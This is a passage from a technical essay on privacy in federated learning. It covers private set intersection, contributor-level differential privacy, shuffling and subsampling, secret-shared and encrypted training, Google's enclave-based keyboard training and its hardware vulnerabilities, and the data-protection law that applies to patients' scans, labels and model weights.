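In a common version, the hospitals turn each patient's ID into a number $x$, and each hospital picks a secret exponent, $a$ for A and $b$ for B. A sends $x^a$ for each of its patients, and B raises these numbers to the power $b$ and returns them in the same order. B also sends $x^b$ for its own patients, and A raises those to the power $a$. Since $(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a$, a patient on both lists produces the same number twice. At each step the hospitals keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime, which makes it infeasible to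 work back from $x^a$ to $x$.

Suppose instead that it wraps round at 23, $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 5. A has patients 2 and 3, and B has patients 2 and 4.

1. A sends 8 and 4. B returns 16 and 12.
2. B sends 9 and 12. A turns these into 16 and 3.
3. The number 16 is on both lists, so A knows that its first patient is also B's patient.

A learns this because B returned the numbers in order. If B shuffles them first, A can count the matches but can't tell which patients matched. The hospitals then have to train on shared patients whom neither can identify, which they can do in two main ways.

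In *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) train on everyone who is on either list. They argue that many hospitals and banks can't use ordinary matching because they aren't allowed to reveal who their patients or customers are. In their method, everyone gets a coded ID, and each party recognises only the codes of its own people. When a batch includes a code that a party doesn't recognise, it makes up the missing data. The party with the features copies those of a random real person, and the party with the labels uses the more common label, such as "did not click".

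The made-up data have to be hard to tell from real data. When the first party sent random numbers in place of its network's outputs, a standard outlier test distinguished them from real outputs almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. Copied records reduced the AUC to 0.51, about the same as guessing. Made-up labels were a little easier to spot, with an AUC of 0.58.

Compared with training on the real matches alone, the model's AUC on advertising data fell by 0.4% when a quarter of each party's data was made up, 1.3% when half was and 5.1% when 95% was. The extra computation may be a bigger drawback than the lost accuracy. For example, two hospitals with 10,000 patients each, including 2,000 in common, would train on 18,000 records instead of 2,000. The rule for labels also works only when there are two possible labels and one is much more common than the other.

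The alternative is to train only on the shared patients but keep the table of their joined records in secret shares, like the split weights in VMask. The hospitals can compute on the table together, but neither can read it. The usual protocol for this, circuit-based private set intersection, pads the table with dummy rows. According to *IDCloak* (2025), the padding can triple training time and network traffic.

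*Bifrost* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the padding. Each hospital's rows go through two shuffles, one chosen by each hospital, so both know that, say, row 1 of one shuffled table matches row 4 of the other, but neither knows whose rows they are. In a test with 10,000 skin images held by one party and the matching diagnoses held by the other, the join took 7 seconds, against 74 for the circuit-based protocol. One pass of training a simple model on the shares then took 40 minutes instead of 62.

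The 7 seconds exclude preparation that the parties can do in advance, which averaged more than three hours across eight datasets. Even so, hiding the matches adds relatively little overhead for a hospital that has already decided to train on secret shares. For a hospital that would otherwise use ordinary vertical training, most of the overhead comes from the slower training on secret shares.

Both methods still reveal how many people the lists have in common, and that count can be enough to expose one of those people. Hospital A could run the matching twice, leaving out one patient the second time, and see whether the count falls by one. The security proofs don't cover this, because they apply to a single run.

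### Protecting a whole contributor

The finished model can still reveal membership even if the matches are hidden. Differential privacy limits this, but the protection depends on whether the guarantee covers a single record or all of a contributor's data.

Hu and colleagues tested record-level noise as a defence against source inference. On photographs, it reduced the attack's success from 55.8% to 19.5%, but the model's accuracy fell from 70.1% to 9.9%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The results on other datasets were similar. Even with the noise, the server could trace records to their contributors slightly better than by chance.

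A record-level guarantee also does very little to hide whether a hospital took part. Removing a hospital means removing all its records, and the guarantee weakens with each one. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 for one record, it is $3{,}000 \times 0.01 = 30$ for hospital B's 3,000 scans, which gives no protection in practice.

Contributor-level privacy avoids this by clipping each client's whole update to a maximum length $S$. The noise needed to hide a client is then proportional to $S$, no matter how many records the client has.

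This works well for phones and badly for hospitals because the noise added to the total doesn't depend on the number of clients. Suppose that noise has a standard deviation of $5S$. Google's recent training rounds use 6,500 devices, so the noise in the average would be $5S/6{,}500$, less than a thousandth of the most one device may contribute. With three hospitals it would be $5S/3$, more than any hospital's whole update.

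Daly and colleagues report progress on this for Google's keyboard. They measure privacy loss in zCDP, which adds up across training rounds. A new English model had a loss of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the one in use, and users typed just as fast with it. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the standard conversion gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. These guarantees protect a device's participation as well as its data, but whoever receives the uploads can still see which devices sent them.

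### Removing the sender's name

Shuffling hides which client sent each upload. Each client adds a little noise to its message, and an intermediary removes the names and mixes up the order before passing the messages to the server.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question by randomised response with $\varepsilon = 1$, each giving a false answer 27% of the time. If the server knows who sent each answer, it can infer something about a person from their "yes". After shuffling, it can learn only how many answers are "yes". If the true answer is "no" for everyone, it will see about 269 false yeses, with a standard deviation of about 14. Changing one person's true answer to "yes" raises the expected count by less than 0.5, which the variation in everyone else's answers easily hides. Shuffling therefore gives stronger privacy with the same noise, or the same privacy with less noise. *Shuffled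 Model of Federated Learning* (2020) applies this to model updates and combines it with a random choice of clients in each round.

But a model update is much more distinctive than a yes-or-no answer. If hospital C treats only children, the server may recognise its update without a name, for the same reason that source inference works best on clients with unusual data. The local noise has to hide such features, because with only three clients, no other update is similar enough to be confused with C's.

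Shuffling also requires an intermediary that won't record who sent what. Fung and colleagues' system, TorMentor, instead uses Tor, a public network that passes each message through several relays to hide where it came from. The organisation that wants the model never communicates with the clients. A temporary program called a broker, reachable only through Tor, collects the updates, publishes the finished model and shuts down. Clients choose how much noise to add to their own updates, so nobody finds out which of them wanted strong privacy.

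Fung and colleagues suggest this for hospitals that don't trust any one member of the group to coordinate training. One hospital would run the broker and the others would connect anonymously through Tor. In a test with 200 clients around the world, each with 14 megabytes of data, training a simple model took 67 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a similar system without Tor. A group of hospitals could easily accept that delay, though larger models would send far more data through the network. Tor's anonymity also depends on no attacker being able to watch the whole network, and the broker needs defenses against anonymous clients who submit harmful updates.

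### Why a secret sample protects the inputs

Anonymity can also strengthen the protection of the data themselves. Suppose each client joins a round with probability $q$, and the server doesn't find out who joined. Let $P_0$ be the probability of some result when a given client is absent. If the client is present, an $\varepsilon$-differentially private round makes that result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. Since the client is absent with probability $1-q$, the overall probability of the result is at most

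$$(1-q)\,P_0 + q\,e^{\varepsilon} P_0 = \bigl(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\bigr)\,P_0$$

The effective privacy parameter is therefore

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\bigl(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\bigr)$$

If $q$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, this is $\ln 1.0172$, or about 0.017. Researchers call the effect privacy amplification by subsampling. It helps much less in a small group. If each of three hospitals joins with probability one third, $\varepsilon$ falls only from 1 to 0.45.

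If the server knows which clients joined a round, the calculation no longer applies. Each client that took part has the original $\varepsilon$ of 1 for that round, and the rest have no privacy loss from it.

Keeping the sample secret helps less over a whole training run than in a single round. Suppose a client joins 10 of 1,000 rounds. If the server knows which ones, the client's losses add up to an $\varepsilon$ of 10. If it doesn't, the client has a loss of 0.017 in every round. Simple addition gives 17, but many small losses partly cancel out, and a standard result called advanced composition brings the total down to about 3.1, with $\delta$ at one in a million. In this example, secrecy makes the guarantee about three times as strong over the whole run, compared with about sixty times in a single round.

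Keeping participation secret is hard. *Usable Differential Privacy* (2018), a study of a tool for sharing research data, warns against relying on amplification if anyone could find out who was in the sample. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2022) showed in *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* that when clients have large local datasets, an observer may be able to tell from the output of joint training which clients took part. Random participation still gave better guarantees than only sampling records within each client, but hospitals can't expect the full benefit of amplification.

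Even the number of participants can reveal whether a particular client took part. An attacker who knows what all the other clients did in a round can count the messages and see whether there is one more than expected. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, point out that the usual privacy guarantees assume nobody sees this number, although a server that adds up messages normally does.

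They suggest that clients randomly send extra "dummy" messages containing only zeros plus the usual noise. These add only noise to the total, and if messages are anonymous, the server can't tell them from real ones. In their tests, with a well-chosen distribution of dummies, hiding the number of participants this way weakened the privacy guarantee by less than 1% once the average number of dummies matched the normal variation in the size of a round. If a million phones each join with probability 0.01, a round has about 10,000 participants, give or take 100, so about 100 dummies would be enough, adding 1% to the traffic.

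Google's new system doesn't yet get the benefit of a secret sample. Daly and colleagues report that the operator can't read the encrypted uploads but can see which ones each round uses. One English model used 6,500 of 11.8 million uploads per round, or about one in 1,800, so hiding the selection could have made a real difference to privacy. The researchers propose either shuffling the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify, or having the program request more uploads than it needs and use only some of them.

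For now, the system gets better privacy guarantees by collecting all the uploads in advance and scheduling each device's appearances as far apart as possible. A device took part at most three times in 5,000 rounds, compared with up to eight in the old system, which had to use whichever phones were available.

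## The view that everything should be hidden at once, by encryption or by hardware

Most of the defences described so far protect only one asset from one observer. Secure aggregation hides a hospital's update from the company, but another hospital can still infer private information from the averaged model. A shop that disguises its gradients still helps to train the platform's half of the network, which may then predict the labels. Some researchers therefore want systems in which no party sees anything except the result everyone has agreed to release.

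Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini (2025), in *FuSeFL*, criticize many private training methods for hiding the data but giving the weights to every client. A client could then misuse the model or probe it for information about other clients' patients.

In principle, the three hospitals and the company could give everything to an outsider they all trusted, who would train the model for them. Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2020), in *Poseidon*, object that the confidentiality agreements are slow and expensive to negotiate, and that one breach at the outsider would expose everyone's data. Cryptography and special hardware can achieve the same outcome without the outsider. Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning*, define that outcome as each party learning nothing about the others' data beyond what the result implies, and nothing about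 the model during training beyond what it could learn from its own data.

### Training on secret shares

One cryptographic method uses two servers, run by organisations that have promised not to collude. Each hospital splits every pixel and every diagnosis into two secret shares, like those in VMask, and sends one to each server. The company does the same with all the model's weights.

To add two hidden numbers, each server adds the shares it holds. Multiplication is harder, because each server holds only one share of each number. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$. The servers receive shares of all three before training starts. Suppose they want to multiply a patient's measurement, $x = 7$, by a weight, $w = 5$, and the arithmetic wraps round at 100.

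| | Server 1's share | Server 2's share | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| $w$ | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| $a$ | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| $b$ | 72 | 37 | 9 |
| $c$ | 14 | 13 | 27 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of $a$ from its share of $x$. They exchange the results, 12 and −8, and add them to get $E = x - a = 4$.
2. They do the same with $w$ and $b$, exchanging 9 and −13, to get $F = w - b = -4$.
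3. Each server computes $F$ times its share of $a$, plus $E$ times its share of $b$, plus its share of $c$. Server 2 also adds $EF$. Server 1 gets 102, which wraps round to 2, and server 2 gets −67, which wraps round to 33.

The new shares add up to 35, the right answer. The method works because

$$xw = (a + E)(b + F) = c + aF + bE + EF$$

The servers learn $E$ and $F$, but these reveal nothing about $x$ and $w$, because $a$ and $b$ are random and the servers use each triple only once. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplication and addition, so the servers can run most of the training loop this way. They need another technique for steps that compare numbers, such as replacing every negative output with zero. AriaNN, the system that FuSeFL builds on, splits the comparison function into two shares. Each party applies its share to a masked input, and the two results add up to the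 answer.

Sav and colleagues dislike this arrangement because the data have to leave the hospitals, even if only as shares. The servers also gain nothing from the model, so only the fear of a damaged reputation keeps them honest. FuSeFL avoids outside computing servers by having the clients train in pairs:

1. Two servers each hold one share of the model. One sends its share to hospital A and the other sends its share to hospital B.
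2. A and B split their records into shares, keep one share each and exchange the others.
3. They train the model together on the shares.
4. Each hospital returns its share of the trained model to the server it came from. The servers average the shares from all the pairs and choose new pairs for the next round.

If A and B combined their shares, they would have the whole model. FuSeFL therefore assumes that one of the servers is trustworthy, and routes messages through it so that clients don't learn who their partners are. This might work with thousands of clients, but in a group of three, A knows that its partner must be B or C.

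Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini trained three small networks on handwritten digits and reached 97.2% to 99.2% accuracy, at most 0.8 points below AriaNN's centralised training. They report that, with 16,000 clients, a pass through the data was up to 13.6 times as fast as with the federated version of AriaNN, in which one server trains with every client. They ran the processes on a single four-core machine rather than on a real network of that size.

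### Splitting the decryption key

Homomorphic encryption lets hospitals compute on encrypted weights, but somebody has to hold the key. Froelicher and colleagues' system, SPINDLE, and its successor, Poseidon, split the key among all the parties. An encrypted message $m$ has two parts, $c_0$ and $c_1$, and the secret key $s$ is the sum of the hospitals' pieces:

$$m \approx c_0 + c_1 s = c_0 + c_1 s_A + c_1 s_B + c_1 s_C$$

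As a toy example, let $c_0 = -26$ and $c_1 = 3$, and let the three pieces of the key be 2, 5 and 4. Each hospital multiplies its piece by $c_1$, which gives 6, 15 and 12. Adding these to $c_0$ gives the message, 7. Nobody can decrypt it if one hospital refuses to take part. Here, anyone could divide hospital A's contribution by 3 to find its piece of the key. The real scheme prevents this by using polynomials with thousands of coefficients and adding a little noise to each contribution.

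In Poseidon, training works like this:

1. The hospitals agree on the number of layers, the size of each layer, the learning rate and the number of rounds, and create their keys.
2. Hospital A encrypts the starting weights and sends them to the others.
3. Each hospital combines its own unencrypted records with the encrypted weights. Everything it computes from them, including the gradient, comes out encrypted.
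4. The hospitals add up their encrypted gradients, and A applies the total to the encrypted weights without being able to read either.

The encryption supports only addition and multiplication, so Poseidon replaces other functions with polynomials that approximate them. The hospitals must also work together to refresh a ciphertext after a limited number of multiplications.

The weights stay encrypted even after training. To diagnose a patient, a hospital encrypts the scan, and the group runs the model on it and converts the answer into a form that only that hospital can decrypt. No hospital can decrypt the model alone, but if one leaves with its piece of the key, nobody can use the model any more.

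SPINDLE trained only simple statistical models. With a million records spread over 160 parties, it fitted a logistic regression with 32 features in under three minutes. Poseidon extended the method to neural networks, which took much longer:

| Network and data | Parties | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 30,000 records with 23 features | 10 | 8.7 minutes |
| Three layers, 60,000 handwritten digits | 10 | 1.4 hours |
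| Convolutional network, 60,000 small photographs | 50 | 175 hours |

These systems date from 2020, and it is unclear how large a network anyone has trained entirely under encryption as of 2026. Encrypted inference gives some idea of the difficulty, since it needs only the forward pass of training. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), most tests of encrypted inference use models no larger than BERT, a language model from 2018. One system ran a model with 7 billion parameters but took about five minutes per token, so a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours. Training a model of that size would require far more computation than answering a few questions with it.

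### What encryption leaves visible

None of these systems hides everything on the 2018 list. Poseidon's parties openly agree on the architecture, and FuSeFL's clients must know it to run their part of the training. Neither system therefore gives much help to a company that wants to keep an unusual network design secret.

Message sizes and timing can also reveal information. A share is as large as the data it hides, so hospital A can estimate how many scans hospital B has from the size of B's shares. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini leave timing and traffic analysis to other defences.

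These systems still reveal the output that the parties agreed to share. After training, FuSeFL's servers can combine their shares into an ordinary model, and whoever receives it can run all the usual attacks on a trained model. Poseidon reveals only predictions, but Sav and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be able to use them to infer whether a record was in the training data. Froelicher and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy to limit what the output reveals.

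All three systems also assume that the parties are honest-but-curious. Poseidon and SPINDLE tolerate collusion among all but one of the parties, while FuSeFL can't tolerate collusion between its two servers. Encryption makes it harder to notice a participant who sends harmful updates, since nobody can look at the updates.

### Google's 2026 keyboard system

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, offers similar secrecy at close to normal speed, because the processor decrypts the data internally and computes on them in the ordinary way. The keyboard system that Daly and colleagues announced in October 2026 works this way. It builds on one that Google already used for statistics, which Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe. Training has two stages, with a key service in between:

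1. A phone gets an encryption key from the key service, which itself runs in enclaves. It also gets an access policy, which lists the exact programs that may process the data.
2. The phone checks that the service's software and the policy both appear in a public log. It then encrypts its training data, attaches the policy and uploads them.
3. When Google starts a training run, the key service checks which code the enclaves are running. It releases the decryption keys only if that code matches the policy.
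4. A main enclave runs the training program and shares the work with other enclaves, after checking their code too.
5. The program adds noise inside the enclave and releases only the resulting model.

The public log contains the training program, so outsiders can read how it limits each phone's influence and adds noise. The key service keeps a record of what each program has released. Without that record, Google could restart a run from an old backup, make it repeat a round with fresh noise, and average the results to remove some of the noise. For example, if a program that releases a model every 10 rounds crashes in round 206, it can resume from a state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

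Daly and colleagues compared the new system with the old one, in which phones computed the updates themselves. The table gives their results for an English language model. The noise multiplier is the amount of noise relative to the most one device can contribute.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier needed for a privacy loss (zCDP) of 0.232 over 5,000 rounds | 9.54 | 5.16 |
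| Fewest rounds between two appearances of a device | 561 | 1,822 |
| Training time of the model in the live test | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In a live test that gave each version to 3.5 million devices, the new model matched the old one's typing speed with a third of the privacy loss. The new system needs less noise because each device's appearances are spaced further apart.

The new system also uses data from more people. Over 38 days, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available to train a Japanese model. Another 20.5 million never received work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The old system therefore favoured phones that were often plugged in and connected to Wi-Fi. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. But so far Google has trained only models with up to 10 million parameters this way, and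 larger ones may require enclaves with graphics processors.

### Records that leave the phone

The uploads break the original rule that raw records never leave the device, but Daly and colleagues argue that they fit the 2024 definition of federated learning, which instead requires clients to keep control of their data. Under the old system, users could inspect the software on their own phones with a lot of effort, but not on the server. Now a phone can check which programs may ever process its data before it uploads anything, and users can still refuse to take part.

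I think this argument holds as long as the enclaves work. But an attacker who obtained the keys for the new system could read what people had typed, from millions of phones at once, whereas one who defeated secure aggregation would still have to reconstruct the text from updates.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) proposes a design that entrusts less to the enclave. Phones compute their own updates, and a small enclave only adds them up and applies the noise. In each round, a random group of phones checks that the server hasn't restarted the enclave from an old state. A dishonest server can't predict which phones it would need to control, so the chance of a forged proof getting through can be as low as one in 100 million. This design gives up the advantage of having all the data in advance, but a broken enclave would expose only updates.

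### Limits that Google's researchers admit

Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet stop leaks through side channels, which are clues such as the length of an encrypted message, the time a program takes or the order in which it uses memory. Chip makers offer limited help. According to its *TDXRay* notice, AMD doesn't promise that its enclaves protect against known side channels.

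The public log also has a gap, because a training program can load a secret procedure while it runs and apply it to each person's data separately. Google might use this to hide a clever way of turning typed text into training examples. The privacy guarantee still holds, because one person's data affect only one result, and the program limits the size of that result before adding noise. Auditors can verify how little the model reveals about any one person, but they can't see what the procedure extracts or what Google is trying to learn about everyone.

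Uploads are also supposed to expire. The key service deletes each key after a set time. If the limit is 30 days, a run that starts after six days of collection has 24 days to finish. But the service has no trustworthy clock and relies on the time that Google's computers report. Cheu and colleagues argue that the operator has a reason to report it accurately, because phones reject keys that look expired or not yet valid. That reason disappears once the operator has all the data it needs. Outsiders also can't check that deletion happens on time.

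The guarantees also assume that the chip maker doesn't collude with Google.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the kinds of enclave that Google uses. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. In 2025, a team at KU Leuven extracted data from protected servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on newer machines for under $1,000.

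The devices sit between the memory and the motherboard. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server chips always encrypt a given value at a given memory address in the same way, so an attacker watching the traffic can recognise repeated values. Chuang and colleagues used this to obtain the secret keys with which an Intel machine proves that it is running a genuine enclave. Anyone with those keys can make an unprotected computer pass as a genuine enclave. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reported another device, which discards data on the way to memory so that the processor keeps reading old values. On Intel's system, an attacker can also use it to forge the proof.

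Manufacturers can't fix the encryption with a software update. AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), ruled out any fix because its enclaves aren't meant to resist physical attacks, and Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), took the same position. Users therefore have to trust whoever has the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's design, points out that this is usually the company whose software the enclave is supposed to protect against. Guarding a data centre keeps strangers away from the motherboard but doesn't protect users from the data centre's owner.

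Other attacks need only software, which is more worrying because enclaves are supposed to resist a malicious operator's software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted a root secret from AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors. With it, an attacker can forge proof that the machine has the latest security updates. *Mior* (2026) lets a malicious operator read and change an AMD enclave's memory, and *SKYFALL* leaks data from inside AMD processors.

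These results matter for Google's system because its key service checks such proofs to decide which programs can receive the keys. The service requires a minimum version of AMD's security software, but a forged proof could list any version. If the service accepted a forged proof, it might release the keys to a program outside any enclave. There is no public evidence here that anyone has done this to Google, and Daly and colleagues note only that current enclaves have known limitations.

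A genuine proof isn't always enough either. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine encryption with such a proof. An attacker can let a client check a legitimate server and then divert the client's data to a compromised machine. The flaw affects the system Meta uses for private AI features in WhatsApp. Google's phones check a signed key from the key service instead of relying on a live connection to the training program, so the same attack may not work on them.

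### Enclaves inside the hospital

Intel's OpenFL, as Daly and colleagues describe it, can also run an enclave on each client's machine. In the example, the company would send its model to an enclave inside hospital A, and the enclave would train it on A's scans. The scans would stay in the hospital, and the hospital's staff would be unable to read the weights. Before accepting the update, an enclave on the company's server would check that A had run the agreed training code. This protects the model without the damaged copies or changing weights of the earlier methods, and it makes tampering with the training harder. The server's check doesn't cover the data, so a hospital could still run the approved code on false records.

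OpenFL was designed for SGX, an older type of Intel enclave. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is replacing SGX with TDX. Physical attacks are a bigger problem for this arrangement than for Google's. The company that owns the model wants to stop the hospital from copying it, but the hospital owns the machine and can open it at any time. A device costing less than $1,000 may justify its price to someone who wants a model worth millions.

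## How the four assets differ in sensitivity

Encrypting everything makes training slow, and enclaves require trust in the chip maker and don't withstand physical attacks. Most groups therefore have to choose what to protect first. Vepakomma and colleagues listed the four assets without ranking them. *Private and Secure Distributed Deep Learning* (Allaart, Amiri and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for keeping data or models private: legal rules, competition and ethics. Different reasons apply to different assets, so the table compares the assets on five tests for the three hospitals and the software company.

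| Test | Scans (inputs) | Diagnoses (labels) | Model details | Contributor identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does disclosure harm? | The patient | The patient | The company | The patient, sometimes the hospital |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | No | No | Partly, with a newer model | Not for the patient |
| How much has to leak? | Enough to recognise or diagnose someone | One bit or less | Most of the weights, or many answers | One bit for membership |
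| Could an outsider guess it? | Hardly ever | Often, if one answer is common | The architecture perhaps, the weights never | Yes, if the hospitals announce the project |
| Which law covers it? | Data protection and health privacy law | The same | Mainly trade-secret law | Data protection law for patients, mostly contracts for hospitals |

A company whose weights are stolen can sue, and it can train a better model that makes the stolen one less valuable, but a patient whose records leak can't get a new medical history. Genetic data are an extreme case because they last for life and relatives share them. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, points out that keeping a genetic dataset away from a person's relatives doesn't stop others from using the relatives' genes to identify that person.

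Exposing a business secret can do more lasting harm than exposing personal data. A record that someone bought shoes last spring will probably matter little in a year, but a company that loses an unpatented invention to a competitor may never get its lead back.

### One bit against eight million

A yes-or-no label takes up one bit, while a greyscale scan of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at eight bits per pixel, takes up about 8.4 million. The scan contains less information than that, because neighbouring pixels are similar, but still far more than the label. All 10,000 yes-or-no diagnoses from the three hospitals would fit into 1,250 bytes, about a thousandth of the size of one scan. A defence that blocks 99.9% of what leaves a hospital could therefore hide nearly all of every image and still let every diagnosis through.

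A label often carries less than one bit, because some answers are more likely than others. If a share $p$ of people have the answer "yes", the average information in a label is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is one bit when $p$ is 50% and 0.29 bits when it is 5%, but these are averages over all patients. When 5% of patients have a disease, learning that a patient has it provides $\log_2(1/0.05)$, or 4.3 bits, while learning that a patient does not have it provides only 0.07. Most of the information, and usually most of the harm, concerns the few patients who are ill.

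Protecting a label means preventing even a fraction of a bit from leaking. Randomised response with $\varepsilon = 1$ reveals at most 0.16 bits about each yes-or-no label.

An image can leak many more bits before anyone can recognise it, but an attacker may not need a good reconstruction. Picking one patient out of 10,000 takes only about 13 bits, so a blurred image may be enough for an attacker who has a set of candidates to compare it with. Learning only whether the scan shows a tumour takes one bit.

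### Guessing a secret and checking the guess

Labels are easy to guess when one answer is much more common than the other, as with purchases.

A secret with few possible values has a further weakness, because an attacker can try them all. A yes-or-no label has two possible values, and a record from a group of three hospitals has three possible sources. Nobody can list every possible chest scan, but an attacker who already has a copy of one can use membership inference to check whether it was in the training data. This attack reveals only that the hospital used the scan.

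Architectures are also fairly easy to guess because many companies start from published designs. The weights are impossible to guess, though a competitor may be able to imitate the model without them.

### What the law protects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It doesn't distinguish between inputs and labels, and it doesn't protect companies' own secrets. Article 9 prohibits processing health data, genetic data and certain other sensitive data unless an exception applies. The regulation defines health data to include information about healthcare services that reveals a person's state of health. A cancer clinic's patient list would therefore count as health data even if it contained no diagnoses.

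In the US, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is narrower, covering only identifiable health information held by healthcare providers, insurers, data clearinghouses and companies working for them. It usually doesn't cover an advertiser that works out someone's illness from their browsing. A hospital can take data outside the rule by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and full-face photographs, provided it doesn't know that the remaining data could identify someone. It can also have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The list of identifiers wasn't designed for model updates, so a hospital would probably need an expert to assess those.

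Trade-secret law protects the company's model. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of the same year have similar requirements: the information must be secret, it must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that sends its weights to every hospital each round would be wise to have the hospitals sign confidentiality agreements first. Both laws also allow reverse engineering in many circumstances, so others may be able to lawfully copy a model using its answers unless a contract forbids it.

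Contracts do much less to make personal data anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, sets out a test for anonymity in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Data are anonymous for a party if it has only an insignificant chance of identifying someone by means it is reasonably likely to use. Under the draft, a contract that bans identification can support technical protection but doesn't count as a legal prohibition. The hospitals therefore can't make their updates anonymous just by having the company promise not to reconstruct any scans.

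Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. If the company trains the model on the hospitals' behalf, regulators would judge the data it receives from the hospitals' point of view, so the data would be personal for the company too, even if it couldn't identify anyone. If the company acts independently, regulators would consider its own ability to identify people. The EDPB considers detailed records about individuals more vulnerable than totals, which suggests that separate cut-layer outputs for each patient need more scrutiny than an average over thousands of patients.

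The draft also covers inferences about people. If a bank uses old loan records to predict that a new applicant will default, the prediction is personal data about the applicant, but this doesn't make the loan records personal data, because the applicant was never in them. For harder cases, the EDPB suggests trying to draw the same conclusion about a person from two versions of the data, one produced with that person's record and one without it. If the conclusion depends on the record, the data relate to that person. Differential privacy rests on the same comparison, although the draft sets no threshold for $\varepsilon$.

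The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. Separately, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. Member states rejected that change in October 2026 but supported new provisions for using sensitive data in AI training, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticised their position for protecting trade secrets while weakening data protection. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so the existing definition remained in force.

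### When a model is itself personal data

The weights may fall under both trade-secret law and the GDPR. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The Board answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), because a model's weights can retain information about people even if its developers never meant the model to reveal any.

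For a model to be anonymous, two things must be very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- that someone with direct access to the model could extract that person's data from it;
- that someone could obtain the data by querying it, even by accident.

Regulators have to judge this case by case. They can take into account who has access to the model, whether the developer used differential privacy and how well the model withstood known attacks. The EDPB warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. Some models fail automatically, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice.

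Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view a few months earlier. It concluded that large language models don't store personal data, so people's rights over their data don't apply to the model itself, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. The attacks that recover text in federated learning don't settle this disagreement, because they use updates and not a finished model.

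In federated learning, every hospital gets direct access to the weights in every round, so limits on queries can't protect the patients' data. Under the Board's approach, if someone could extract a patient's data from the weights, sending the weights to the other hospitals would mean sharing that data, even though no record had left its hospital. A company that wants to sell the finished model also has a reason to protect the patients well, because the GDPR wouldn't apply to a truly anonymous model.

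### Medical imaging

Hospitals usually consider the scans most sensitive and are willing to share the model. In the Federated Tumor Segmentation project, 71 institutions trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. The scans and the outlines doctors had drawn on them stayed at each institution. The institutions published their names and released the final model.

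The labels were probably the least sensitive part of each record, because a tumour outline means little without the scan and everyone in the study had the same disease. Membership in the study was very sensitive because it revealed that diagnosis. In a general screening project, where most patients are healthy, membership would reveal much less, and the labels would reveal much more because they would show who was ill.

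### Advertising and fraud detection

A shop and a platform that train an advertising model together have different priorities. They let each other see which customers they share. The shop hides the labels, the platform hides users' viewing histories, and each keeps its own part of the network.

Replacing customers' names with codes doesn't make the data anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of websites that send an advertising company the pages people visited, along with a code derived from each visitor's device. The company never learns the visitors' names, but it can follow each person from site to site and choose adverts for them, so they are still identifiable.

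The model may need more protection in fraud detection than in the tumour project, where the hospitals could publish the weights. Banks that train a fraud model together will want to hide their customers' transactions and the labels showing which were fraudulent. They may also need to guard the weights, because a criminal who obtained them could try out transactions in private until one passed. The banks could share the weights with each other but with no one else.

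### Drug discovery and MELLODDY

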